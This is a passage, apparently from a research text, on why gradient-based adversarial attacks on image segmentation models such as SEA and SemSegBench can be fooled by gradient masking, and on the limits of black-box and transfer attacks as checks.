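The attacks in SEA, the study by Halmosi and colleagues, and SemSegBench all rely on gradients. If a defence masks gradients, all of these attacks may fail for the same reason, so their agreement would be poor evidence of robustness. Halmosi and colleagues limit their method to differentiable models that always give the same output for the same input, which excludes defences with random or discrete steps unless the attack is adapted to them.

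For image classifiers, AutoAttack includes a black-box attack to guard against gradient masking. Croce and colleagues leave an efficient black-box attack for segmentation to future work, and warn that SEA may overestimate the robustness of defences that rely on masking. They think this is unlikely to affect adversarially trained models.

Testing a model on perturbations made on another model takes less work, and it exposed the masking in CRF-RNN, where the other model was the same network without its last layer. Xiao and colleagues found that perturbations often transfer poorly between independently trained segmentation networks, so a failure to transfer is little evidence that the model is robust.
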